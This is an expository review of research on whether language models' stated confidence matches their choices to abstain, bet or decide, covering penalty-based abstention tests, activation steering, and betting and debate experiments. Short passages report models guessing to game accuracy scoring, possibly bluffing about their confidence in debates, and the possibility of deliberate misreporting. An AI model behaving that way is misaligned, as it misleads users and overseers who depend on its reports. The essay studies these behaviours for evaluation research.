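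Answering is a bet in which the model risks L points to win one, so we can estimate its degree of belief by varying L. If the model answers a question when a mistake loses 3 points but abstains when a mistake loses 4, its degree of belief is between 75% and 80%. We can then compare this range with the percentage the model reports.

Testing and training may make models bad at this. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of language models, like the usual training reward, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model does best by always guessing. Developers use these tests to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters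 of its answers wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself. When they did so, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, presumably because it now guessed when wrong answers carried no penalty.

### Penalties that change nothing

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested the rule directly with a procedure they call RiskEval. The prompt stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "ABSTAIN", and asked for an answer with a confidence level. They varied only the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. They tested ten models on three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

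As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the threshold rose from 9% to 99%, but the models' rate of abstention hardly changed. Their stated confidence did not change either, as it should not, because the size of the penalty is not evidence about whether an answer is right.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties (L) of 10 or more. The researchers divided the points by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, so a wrong answer loses between 0.91 and 0.99 points and a right one earns at most 0.09.

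| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score from following its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
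| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 3n | 88% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Every model would have scored higher by following its own stated confidence, but abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which beats every figure in the table. The stated confidences were much too high on this test, with calibration errors (ECE) between 0.47 and 0.85, so following them would have helped mainly by making the models answer less often. The last column is therefore good evidence that the models' choices did not follow the confidence they reported, but not that the models knew which of their answers were right.

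GPQA Diamond is a fairer test because some of the models were reasonably well calibrated on it. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini had an expected calibration error of 0.09 and an average stated confidence of 86%, but its decision about whether to answer matched the one implied by its stated confidence only 16% of the time. Its average score was −0.181, and it would have scored 0.007 by following its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference on any of the tests.

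A model might have a reason to answer that the points leave out. For example, its training may have made it reluctant to refuse users. This would act as a penalty, C, for abstaining and lower the threshold for answering to (L − C) / (1 + L). *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for users who have to look elsewhere for help when a model refuses. If C is 5, the threshold is 45% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, and 94% when it is 100. So a fixed reluctance to refuse could explain why models seldom abstain at moderate penalties, but not why the abstention rate stays almost flat up to a penalty of 100.

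The points may not matter to the models. If so, we can learn as little about their beliefs from their choices as we can about the Zen monk's from his indifference to bets. Or perhaps a model does act on its own confidence but reports it poorly in the percentage it writes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility but could not test it because they had no access to the internals of many of the models.

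### An internal signal that changes the choice

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues looked for such an internal confidence in a four-phase experiment. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options per question and gave the same 1,000 questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

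In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The team recorded the token probability of the chosen option, calibrated using other questions, and separately asked each model how confident it was. Nobody had yet mentioned abstaining, so the possibility of doing so could not have affected either measure.

In the second phase the team added "abstain" as a fifth option. They told GPT-4o that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them had one, and that "It's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was right on 69.1% of those it answered, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its token confidence from the first phase predicted its abstentions much better than a question's difficulty or subject did.

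The team fitted a curve to these choices and found that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The chance of abstaining changes gradually around that point, falling by about 12 percentage points for a 10-point rise in confidence. The prompt included no penalty, but under the rule above a 77% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 0.77/0.23, so GPT-4o behaved roughly as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3.3 times the reward for a right one.

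Low confidence and abstention could still have a common cause, so in the third phase the team changed the confidence signal itself. They used Gemma 3, whose internal activity they could read and alter. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 without, and subtracted the average activity for the second group from the average for the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident.

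With no push in either direction, Gemma 3 abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, it abstained on 66.5% and got 59.2% of the rest right. Under the strongest push towards high confidence, it abstained on 7.0% and got 53.7% of the rest right. This lower accuracy would be expected if the extra confidence led it to answer questions it should have skipped.

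The push could have changed how confident the model was in the options, or it could have changed the rule that turns a given confidence into a choice. The team separated these effects with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through each of several routes. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to the shift in confidence and 26.2% to the change of rule.

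This split deserves less weight than the change in abstention itself. The team's measure of the shift in confidence includes the probability of the "abstain" option, and Gemma 3 always picked the most probable option, so the supposed cause is very close to the choice it is meant to explain. The team also selected the two groups of 25 by the margin between the best answer and abstaining, so what they added to the model's activity may have encoded a general willingness to answer as well as confidence.

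In the fourth phase the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which the team varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but not by the right amount. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, the switch from answering to abstaining comes at a threshold of about 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80%. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%, even though a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

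How often a model abstained also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The team tried 20 rewordings and used the one with which Gemma 3 always abstained at a threshold of 100%.

### Commitment or correctness

In all four models, verbal confidence helped to predict abstention even after the team accounted for token confidence. This was surprising because verbal confidence was a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Kumaran (2026) followed this up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answers a question and then, in a separate exchange, rates how likely its answer is to be right. Later it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say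 "I don't know".

For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for how well it predicts whether the model will commit and another for how well it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran calls the difference, the first minus the second, the decision–truth gap. A positive gap means that the measure predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. The table gives the median gap across sets of questions.

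| Measure of confidence | Four models answering without reasoning | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, chosen from ten labels | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| Verbal, as a number from 0 to 100 | +0.20 | not measured |
| Token probability | +0.02 | −0.03 |

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4o answered without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B answered with it, and Qwen 3 235B answered both ways. The gap for the ten labels was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set. Token probabilities were available for only seven of those.

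A gap like this can arise even if a model's verbal confidence is an honest estimate of truth. Suppose a model states 90% for ten answers, of which nine are right, and 70% for ten more, of which seven are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it commits whenever its confidence is above 80%, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But its confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and most of the 70% answers are right. The threshold alone produces this gap of 0.34.

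To test this explanation, Kumaran used token confidence as a separate measure of the evidence for each answer, because it was the best guide to correctness in the models without reasoning. Kumaran then estimated the verbal confidence expected from each answer's token confidence and subtracted it from the verbal confidence the model reported. If two answers have the same token confidence but the model rates one "highly likely" and the other "unlikely", their remainders differ. Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy reading of the same truth signal, this remainder would be noise and would predict neither the choice nor correctness.

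After Kumaran removed from the ten-label ratings whatever they shared with token confidence, the remainder predicted the choice in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran instead removed from token confidence whatever it shared with verbal confidence, the remainder predicted both the choice (median 0.63) and correctness (median 0.69).

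Evidence from inside Gemma 4 supports the same conclusion. A probe that read the model's activity just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Kumaran also isolated a pattern of activity that correlated with verbal confidence but not with token confidence. Shifting the model's activity towards the low-confidence end of this pattern made it abstain more often.

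The set-up may explain some of the closeness between verbal confidence and the choice of whether to abstain. In both cases the model judges an answer it has already given, whereas token confidence is measured as it answers. The result still held when a neutral abstention prompt replaced one that urged caution.

A more serious difficulty is that the remainder could consist of the model's mistakes. The dogmatic doctor who is always 95% sure of a diagnosis will prescribe accordingly, so the doctor's confidence predicts the prescription much better than it predicts the disease. The doctor still has an opinion about the disease. If a model misjudges some of its answers, and the same misjudgement affects both its report and its choice, the remainder will predict the choice and not the truth, as Kumaran found. The analysis is therefore evidence against the model applying a threshold to an accurate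 signal, but the model could still be applying one to an inaccurate signal. Kumaran accepts that an estimate can match the truth poorly and still count as confidence.

On either reading, verbal confidence arguably fits Ramsey's idea of belief, since it goes with a readiness to act. It is still a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In the four models without reasoning, its AUROC for correctness was between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token confidence. For these models, token probability is the better way to judge whether an answer is right, although it is less like a belief by Ramsey's standard. In the reasoning models, verbal confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven comparisons.

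But on Ramsey's account, choices also depend on what is at stake. The traveller at the crossroads would walk further to ask the way if taking the wrong road were worse for him. Kumaran held the stakes fixed and so could not test whether a model's choices depend on them.

### Which questions, and how many

The studies seem to disagree about whether models act on their confidence because they measured different things. Kumaran's two studies mostly concern which questions a model leaves unanswered, while Wang and colleagues measured how many it leaves unanswered as the penalty for mistakes rises. A model could skip the questions it is least certain about without skipping more questions when the penalty rises.

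| Study | What the prompt said about mistakes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A penalty from 0.1 to 100 | Abstention hardly moved |
| *Causal Evidence*, phase 2 | Advice to be careful | Models abstained more when less confident |
| *Causal Evidence*, phase 4 | A confidence threshold from 0% to 100% | Abstention rose, but not in step with the threshold |
| Kumaran | Advice to be careful, or none | Verbal confidence predicted the choice |
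| Kalai and colleagues | A reward for abstaining, with the threshold | Abstention rose, but too little |
| Moon | The same, with varied wording | Wording mattered far more than the threshold |

One difference is that in RiskEval the model has to work out the threshold from the points, while in the fourth phase of Kumaran's first study it is given the threshold. Kalai and colleagues also stated the threshold, and they tested more capable models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon reports that at thresholds of 75% and 90% each scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

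Moon's own experiment, published in November 2026, shows how easily one can mistake a response to wording for a response to stakes. It tested 12 versions of small open models from four families, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

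So many abstentions left little room for a rise. But four other open models answered a third or more of the questions under the same wording, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Without the added line, the 12 versions abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. On 40% of the questions, one of them made choices that no fixed degree of belief could explain, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

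Moon also tested whether the models lacked a usable confidence or failed to apply it. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, and gave the threshold. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions. A model that can compare two percentages it is given may therefore still not do so when it has to supply one of them itself.

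Nobody seems to have repeated RiskEval or either of Kumaran's experiments on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest test is Lei and colleagues' study of 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Half of its 15,000 questions have no definite answer, so a model should refuse to answer them. Language models estimated a separate penalty for a mistake on each question, but the prompts did not state these penalties.

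Four of the models also took the test without any hint that they could refuse, and each answered more than 70% of the questions. A hint about refusing improved the overall score of all four. Telling them to assess the risk of each question first helped two of them about as much and barely helped the other two. Newer models were not reliably better at deciding when to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it correctly refused only 62% of the others, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower.

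Lei and colleagues also ranked the responses of five models by stated confidence, instead of only sorting them into answers and refusals. This improved every model's score, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the choice to answer or refuse did not. The result agrees with RiskEval, and comes from newer models that were given no stated penalty.

A developer can avoid the problem by applying the threshold outside the model. Moon asked the models whether their own answers were true, recalibrated the token probabilities of their replies against known results, and kept only the answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. When the models decided for themselves and could reply "I abstain", they answered only 7% of the questions. But when Moon calibrated on one set of questions and applied the result to another,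 the method could do worse than abstaining on everything. It also cannot show that the model believes what it reports, because the developer is the one acting on the confidence.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would combine the strengths of these set-ups and use current models. Researchers would first record verbal and token confidence for each answer without mentioning abstention, since GPT-4o's token probabilities in the fourth phase already reflected the threshold in the prompt. They would then ask the same questions in fresh conversations, using one fixed wording that allows abstention and varying only the penalty, to find the penalty at which the model stops answering each question. If it answers at a penalty of 3 and stops by 5, its choices imply a degree of belief between 75% and 83%, which is consistent with a written "80%" but not a written "95%".

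If a model never stops, the researchers could tell it the probability that its answer is right, as Moon did. If it then follows the rule, it can apply a threshold but had not been using any confidence of its own. If it still doesn't follow the rule, it may be unable to apply it, or the points may not affect its choices.

Researchers could separate belief from readiness to commit by asking for the confidence again after stating the penalty. A belief about an answer should stay at 80% whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 100, while readiness to commit should fall as the penalty rises. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence stayed flat, but so did the models' choices, so the result can't show whether confidence would follow a change in readiness. The test needs a model whose choices respond to the penalty, and the results of Kalai and colleagues suggest that some frontier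 models would qualify. With an open model, researchers could also raise or lower the internal signal, as in Kumaran's third phase, and check whether the written percentage and the stopping point move together.

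## Whether bets, decisions and reports show one belief

Abstaining is only one way to act on a belief, and training may have made language models unusually bad at it. A belief should also guide bets and other decisions. If a model believes a claim to degree 0.25, we should find roughly that figure whether we offer it a bet, tell it to act if the claim's probability is above a certain threshold, or ask it how likely the claim is. Ramsey required such agreement from people before he would say they had a definite degree of belief.

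### One choice in three wordings

The fullest test of this so far is *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, a model read a short profile of an American patient and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions had the higher average result.

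Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the claim was, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these left the standard to the model, for instance by asking whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 formed four matched triplets, and the three prompts in each triplet called for the same act in different words.

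Take a patient who has the disease with probability p. One prompt says to screen if p is at least 20%. Another offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The expected gain is

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

which is positive when p is above 0.2. The third prompt says that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one. Not screening then has an expected cost of 4p and screening one of 1 − p, so screening is cheaper when p is above 0.2. With r in place of 4, all three cutoffs are 1/(r + 1).

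| Instructed threshold | Points gained or lost on the bet | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | +2 or −1 | 2 |
| 20% | +4 or −1 | 4 |
| 10% | +9 or −1 | 9 |
| 5% | +19 or −1 | 19 |

If a model takes the bet at 4 to 1 and refuses it at 2 to 1, it acts as if its degree of belief were between 20% and 33%. We can check whether it reports a probability between 20% and 33%, and whether it screens at a 20% threshold but not at 33%.

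### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder do not treat any of the 16 answers as the belief itself. They suppose that for each case the model has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, and that every answer is a noisy reading of it. The stated probability equals z on average. For each decision prompt there is a cutoff t, and the model becomes more likely to act as z rises past it:

chance of acting / chance of not acting = (odds of z / odds of t)^β

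where the odds of z are z/(1 − z), and β is a positive number that sets how sharply the choice changes. Suppose that t is 0.20 and β is 2. A model with z at 0.20 acts half the time, with z at 0.30 about 75% of the time, and with z at 0.10 about 16% of the time. Smolin and Wilder estimate t and β from the model's own choices, so the fitted cutoff can differ from the one in the prompt.

The formula's simplicity matters because a single number with enough digits could encode any pattern of 16 answers, and a flexible enough theory would fit even a model that answered at random. In this formula, a higher z can only make the model readier to act. When Smolin and Wilder allowed more flexible curves or a second hidden number, the predictions hardly changed.

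They fitted the formula on some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. In a harder test, they used the formula to predict responses to wordings or subjects left out of the fitting. For example, they fitted it only to thresholds and costs, then used it to predict bets. For the most capable models, the AUROC was still close to 1.

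An interpretationist would take this as good evidence of belief. But the concordance index measures how well cases are ranked, and some cases are easy to rank. Almost any sensible answer to any of the 16 prompts would put a healthy 25-year-old below a 75-year-old with high blood pressure. A model can also rank cases consistently and still break the rule it was given. Suppose it states probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for four patients, and the prompt says to screen anyone at 10% or above. If it screens only the last two, its stated probabilities predict its choices perfectly, but it has wrongly turned away the first two.

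The fitted cutoffs are therefore a better test of whether the numbers agree. Smolin and Wilder plot them for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, had the cutoffs closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models' cutoffs also changed with the wording, and these models often needed a higher z to act when the prompt called the choice a bet. The strongest model largely didn't show these effects.

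Smolin and Wilder note that dislike of risk could explain the models' reluctance to bet. Ramsey had the same difficulty with people who hate gambling. In both cases, an observer who relied only on the bets would underestimate the strength of the beliefs.

For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder count only performance above chance, which is a concordance of 0.50. If the full set of answers had a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone had 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. Someone who wants to predict what a strong model will decide can therefore save considerable effort by asking it for a probability. For weak models, the single number was a much poorer summary.

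### What a choice adds to a report

A model's stated probability can predict its choices well and still leave out information the model has picked up about the case. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder, test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) without assuming anything about what the model values.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. In a separate request for diagnoses, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and not in the other 60. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has about each patient, the disease should be about equally common in both groups. Suppose instead that 45% of the first group and 20% of the second turn out to have it. The overall rate is still 30%, so the reports are calibrated, but the diagnoses contain information that the reports lack. The model's values cannot explain the difference.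 It may give much more weight to a missed illness than to a false alarm, but that weighting applies equally to all 100 patients, so it cannot help the model pick out the sick ones.

Yamin and colleagues add a second condition, that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. They prove that if both conditions hold, the model behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent whose beliefs match the stated probabilities. "Roughly rational" is a broad term here, and includes agents that choose partly at random or lean towards a default.

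The study tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, which the models went through five times. For each case, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, so in each one the choices carried some information about the patient that the stated probabilities did not. To measure how much, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the choice together. Adding the choice cut the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three models, though these averages are uncertain. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the extra information. Nine of the 16 combinations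 clearly met the second condition in its strict form, and only one, Llama on the fever task, clearly violated it.

This result could mean that the models have information that their reports leave out, but random variation could also produce it. Two imprecise thermometers together predict a room's temperature better than either does alone. Similarly, a single report and a single choice may each be a noisy reading of one belief. Smolin and Wilder's later results fit this explanation. When they replaced the stated probability with the z inferred from all 16 answers, the choices of highly capable models added very little information about the truth.

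Passing both tests would not prove that a model believes its reports either. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to a failure to refute the reports, and say that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

They also told the models that the stated probability would be scored by its squared error (the Brier rule). This changed the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as asking again did, but changed Llama's considerably more.

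### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of future events in questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models a market price for each event and asked them to bet up to $100 on either side. A model that gives an event a 70% probability should bet on it if the price is 45 cents on the dollar, and against it if the price is 85 cents.

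No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own forecast favoured, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side in most cases. Poor arithmetic does not explain this, because every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side when the event was a fair coin toss with a price of 25 or 75 cents for heads.

The models had not seen the price when they made their forecasts, so they could have learned from it. But someone who treats a price as evidence normally moves towards it without crossing it. If a forecast falls from 70% to 60% because the price is 45 cents, Yes is still a good bet. The prompt seems a likelier source of error. The sample betting prompt that Pal and colleagues print includes a worked example of a bet on Yes but none of a bet on No, which may have pulled the models towards Yes. The direction of a model's bets agreed closely between two versions of the task, one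 that valued money linearly and one that valued it logarithmically, so the bets were fairly consistent with one another, though not with the forecasts.

Two other experiments gave milder results. In one, models answering trivia questions could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They mostly searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and it was close to zero for some combinations of model and measure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models stuck to their answers somewhat more often when they had been confident. This is not a very clean test of belief, because a model trained to be agreeable may give way to a user however confident it is.

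Across the seven models, agreement between confidence and action had an average correlation of 0.51 with accuracy on the task but only 0.17 with calibration. These figures are rough because there were so few models. There is no reason to expect agreement and calibration to be closely linked. The dogmatic doctor acts on every diagnosis despite being badly calibrated, and the weather presenter reads out calibrated figures but acts on something else.

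Pal and colleagues suggest that their measures of confidence may miss whatever the model acts on, and that the model may have no fixed confidence at all. They think both are probably part of the explanation.

### Why the size of a stake is not a probability

Pal and colleagues compared each bet with a forecast. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Michael Todasco (2025) instead let models choose how much to stake and treated the amount as a sign of confidence. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, and three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted which answers would be right. In half of the runs, these three only made predictions. In the other half, they began with 1,000,000 units of play money, "LLMCoin", and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction, gaining the stake if the prediction was correct and losing it otherwise.

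The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without. With only nine runs of each kind, this difference could have arisen by chance (p = .089). Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. Always predicting success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been right 86% of the time, which is better than either group of predictions, although the predictors had to learn from short descriptions and feedback which models were strong.

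The stakes were more informative. Of the 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, 168 (about 99%) were correct. Todasco rightly concludes that betting produces a confidence signal that yes-or-no predictions lack, but we cannot convert that signal into a probability.

Suppose a bettor believes a prediction to degree p, where p is above one half, and stakes s coins at even odds. The expected gain is

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s

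When p is above one half, each extra coin staked raises the expected total by the same amount. Someone who wants the largest expected total should therefore stake the maximum, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. At exactly one half, every stake is equally good.

A more cautious bettor might follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. At even odds, a Kelly bettor who believes the probability of winning is p stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of their money. With 1,000,000 coins, they would stake 40,000 at a belief of 52% and 100,000 at 55%. Todasco allowed no stake above 100,000, so a Kelly bettor would stake the same amount at 55%, 75% and 99%. The table compares the accuracy of the actual bets with the beliefs that would lead a Kelly bettor with 1,000,000 coins to stake the same amounts.

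| Stake in coins | Bets | Predictions that were right | Belief implied by the Kelly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% | 50% to 50.05% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% | 50.05% to 50.5% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% | 50.5% to 52% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% | 52% or more |

The models were either very underconfident or, much more plausibly, not following the rule. Todasco writes that Qwen behaved most like a Kelly bettor, and it may have staked more when it was more confident. But in the first round of one run, it staked one coin on every prediction.

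The budget is a further complication, because it makes a stake depend on how a prediction compares with the others in its round as well as on how likely it is. Each round had 150 predictions, and the total staked could not exceed the bettor's money, which at the start was about 6,700 coins per prediction. A bettor trying only to maximize its expected total would have put 100,000 coins on each of its ten surest predictions and almost nothing on the rest.

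Bets could also be larger in later rounds, because the average bankroll had grown to 4.3 million coins by the last of the four. Accuracy rose too, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Together, these changes would produce some link between stake and accuracy even if the models never distinguished safe predictions from risky ones within a round.

An experimenter who wants a probability should fix the stake and vary the odds, as Smolin and Wilder did, or draw the price at random, as in section 3. Stakes at even odds can still help rank predictions. All of this assumes that a model has some reason to want play money.

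### Two debaters who both expect to win

The bets in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) are reports of confidence. Ten models debated in pairs, for a total of 60 debates. After each of its three speeches, a model privately gave a "confidence bet" from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The prompt encouraged it to think of the number as dollars, but nothing was paid out, and no rule linked the number to a gain or loss.

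The average bet was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last, although only one side can win. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves and this was stated in the prompt, the average still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%, the average began at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that several frontier models similarly became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

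Two debaters can each have coherent beliefs while both claim such high chances of winning, although Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility. The two claims cannot both be right, and as a group the debaters are clearly overconfident. If each debater would pay 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if that debater wins, a bookmaker who sells one to each collects $1.50 and pays out $1. The bookmaker can profit in the same way from any two people who disagree about a match. This would be a Dutch book in the usual sense only if one agent held both tickets, and it is far from obvious whether two copies of a model are one agent.

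The study also compared each bet with the private reasoning the model wrote alongside it. The reasoning included a numerical estimate in 40% to 50% of cases, and in 9% to 20% of those, depending on the version of the experiment, the bet did not match the estimate. Mismatches were most common when the opponent could see the bet, so some of these models may have been bluffing.

### Why the results differ

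The studies' results differ partly because the models differ in capability. Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, three of them small, and Prasad and Nguyen used models of similar age. Smolin and Wilder found that agreement rose with general capability, and their best results came from much newer models.

Strength cannot explain everything, though. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 hardly abstained more often when the penalty for a wrong answer rose a thousandfold. Yet Smolin and Wilder found that the decisions of nine models, including this one, varied systematically with a hidden number. The two results are compatible because the first concerns where a model puts its cutoff and the second concerns how it ranks cases. The results of Wang and colleagues and Kumaran are compatible for the same reason.

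The tasks and their cutoffs also differ. To abstain, a model has to judge its own answer and then withhold it, and it may have been trained always to give one. In the kidney task, "screen" and "do not screen" are both complete answers, so a habit of answering favours neither. Smolin and Wilder's cutoffs all lie between 5% and 33%, while those of Wang and colleagues go as high as 99%. Nobody has shown that even GPT-5.6 Terra would abstain when it is 80% sure of its answer and the stakes require 95%.

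Prompt wording probably explains some of the rest. In all 16 of their prompts, Smolin and Wilder told the model to give its reasoning first, so it could write down an estimate and compare it with the cutoff. Moon's models could not do this when they were told to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Pal and colleagues found that the open models defended their answers more consistently when the prompt also asked for their confidence. Models may act more consistently with their estimates when they have written them down.

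Overall, the evidence suggests that a strong recent model's bets, decisions and reports mostly fit a single probability when it has room to reason and a plain choice between two acts. We should not assume this for older models, more elaborate bets, or cases where the model refuses to answer.

### One model, many conversations

Nearly all these experiments take a report from one conversation and a choice from another, so the model can't just repeat a number it has already written. But this method assumes that the belief belongs to the model as a whole and does not change between conversations.

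Smolin and Wilder tested the assumption by branching. They had a model reason in words about a single case, such as how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without asking for a number. They generated five pieces of reasoning for the case, then asked for a probability five separate times from the end of each. They repeated this for 30 cases in each subject with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

The reasoning that preceded an answer typically explained about half of the variance in the answers to a given case. For example, if the average answers of different branches of reasoning have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and answers within each branch also have a standard deviation of 10 around their average, the branch explains 100/(100 + 100), or half, of the variance. If the model and the case fixed the belief, the choice of reasoning would make no difference.

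In a second experiment, they put all 16 prompts to the model after each piece of reasoning. Reports from one branch predicted decisions in the same branch better than decisions in another, sometimes by a wide margin, though they usually had some success across branches too. So conversations with the same model share something stable, but the model also works something out separately in each one. This is a little like two students who learned from the same teacher but each think through a new problem alone.

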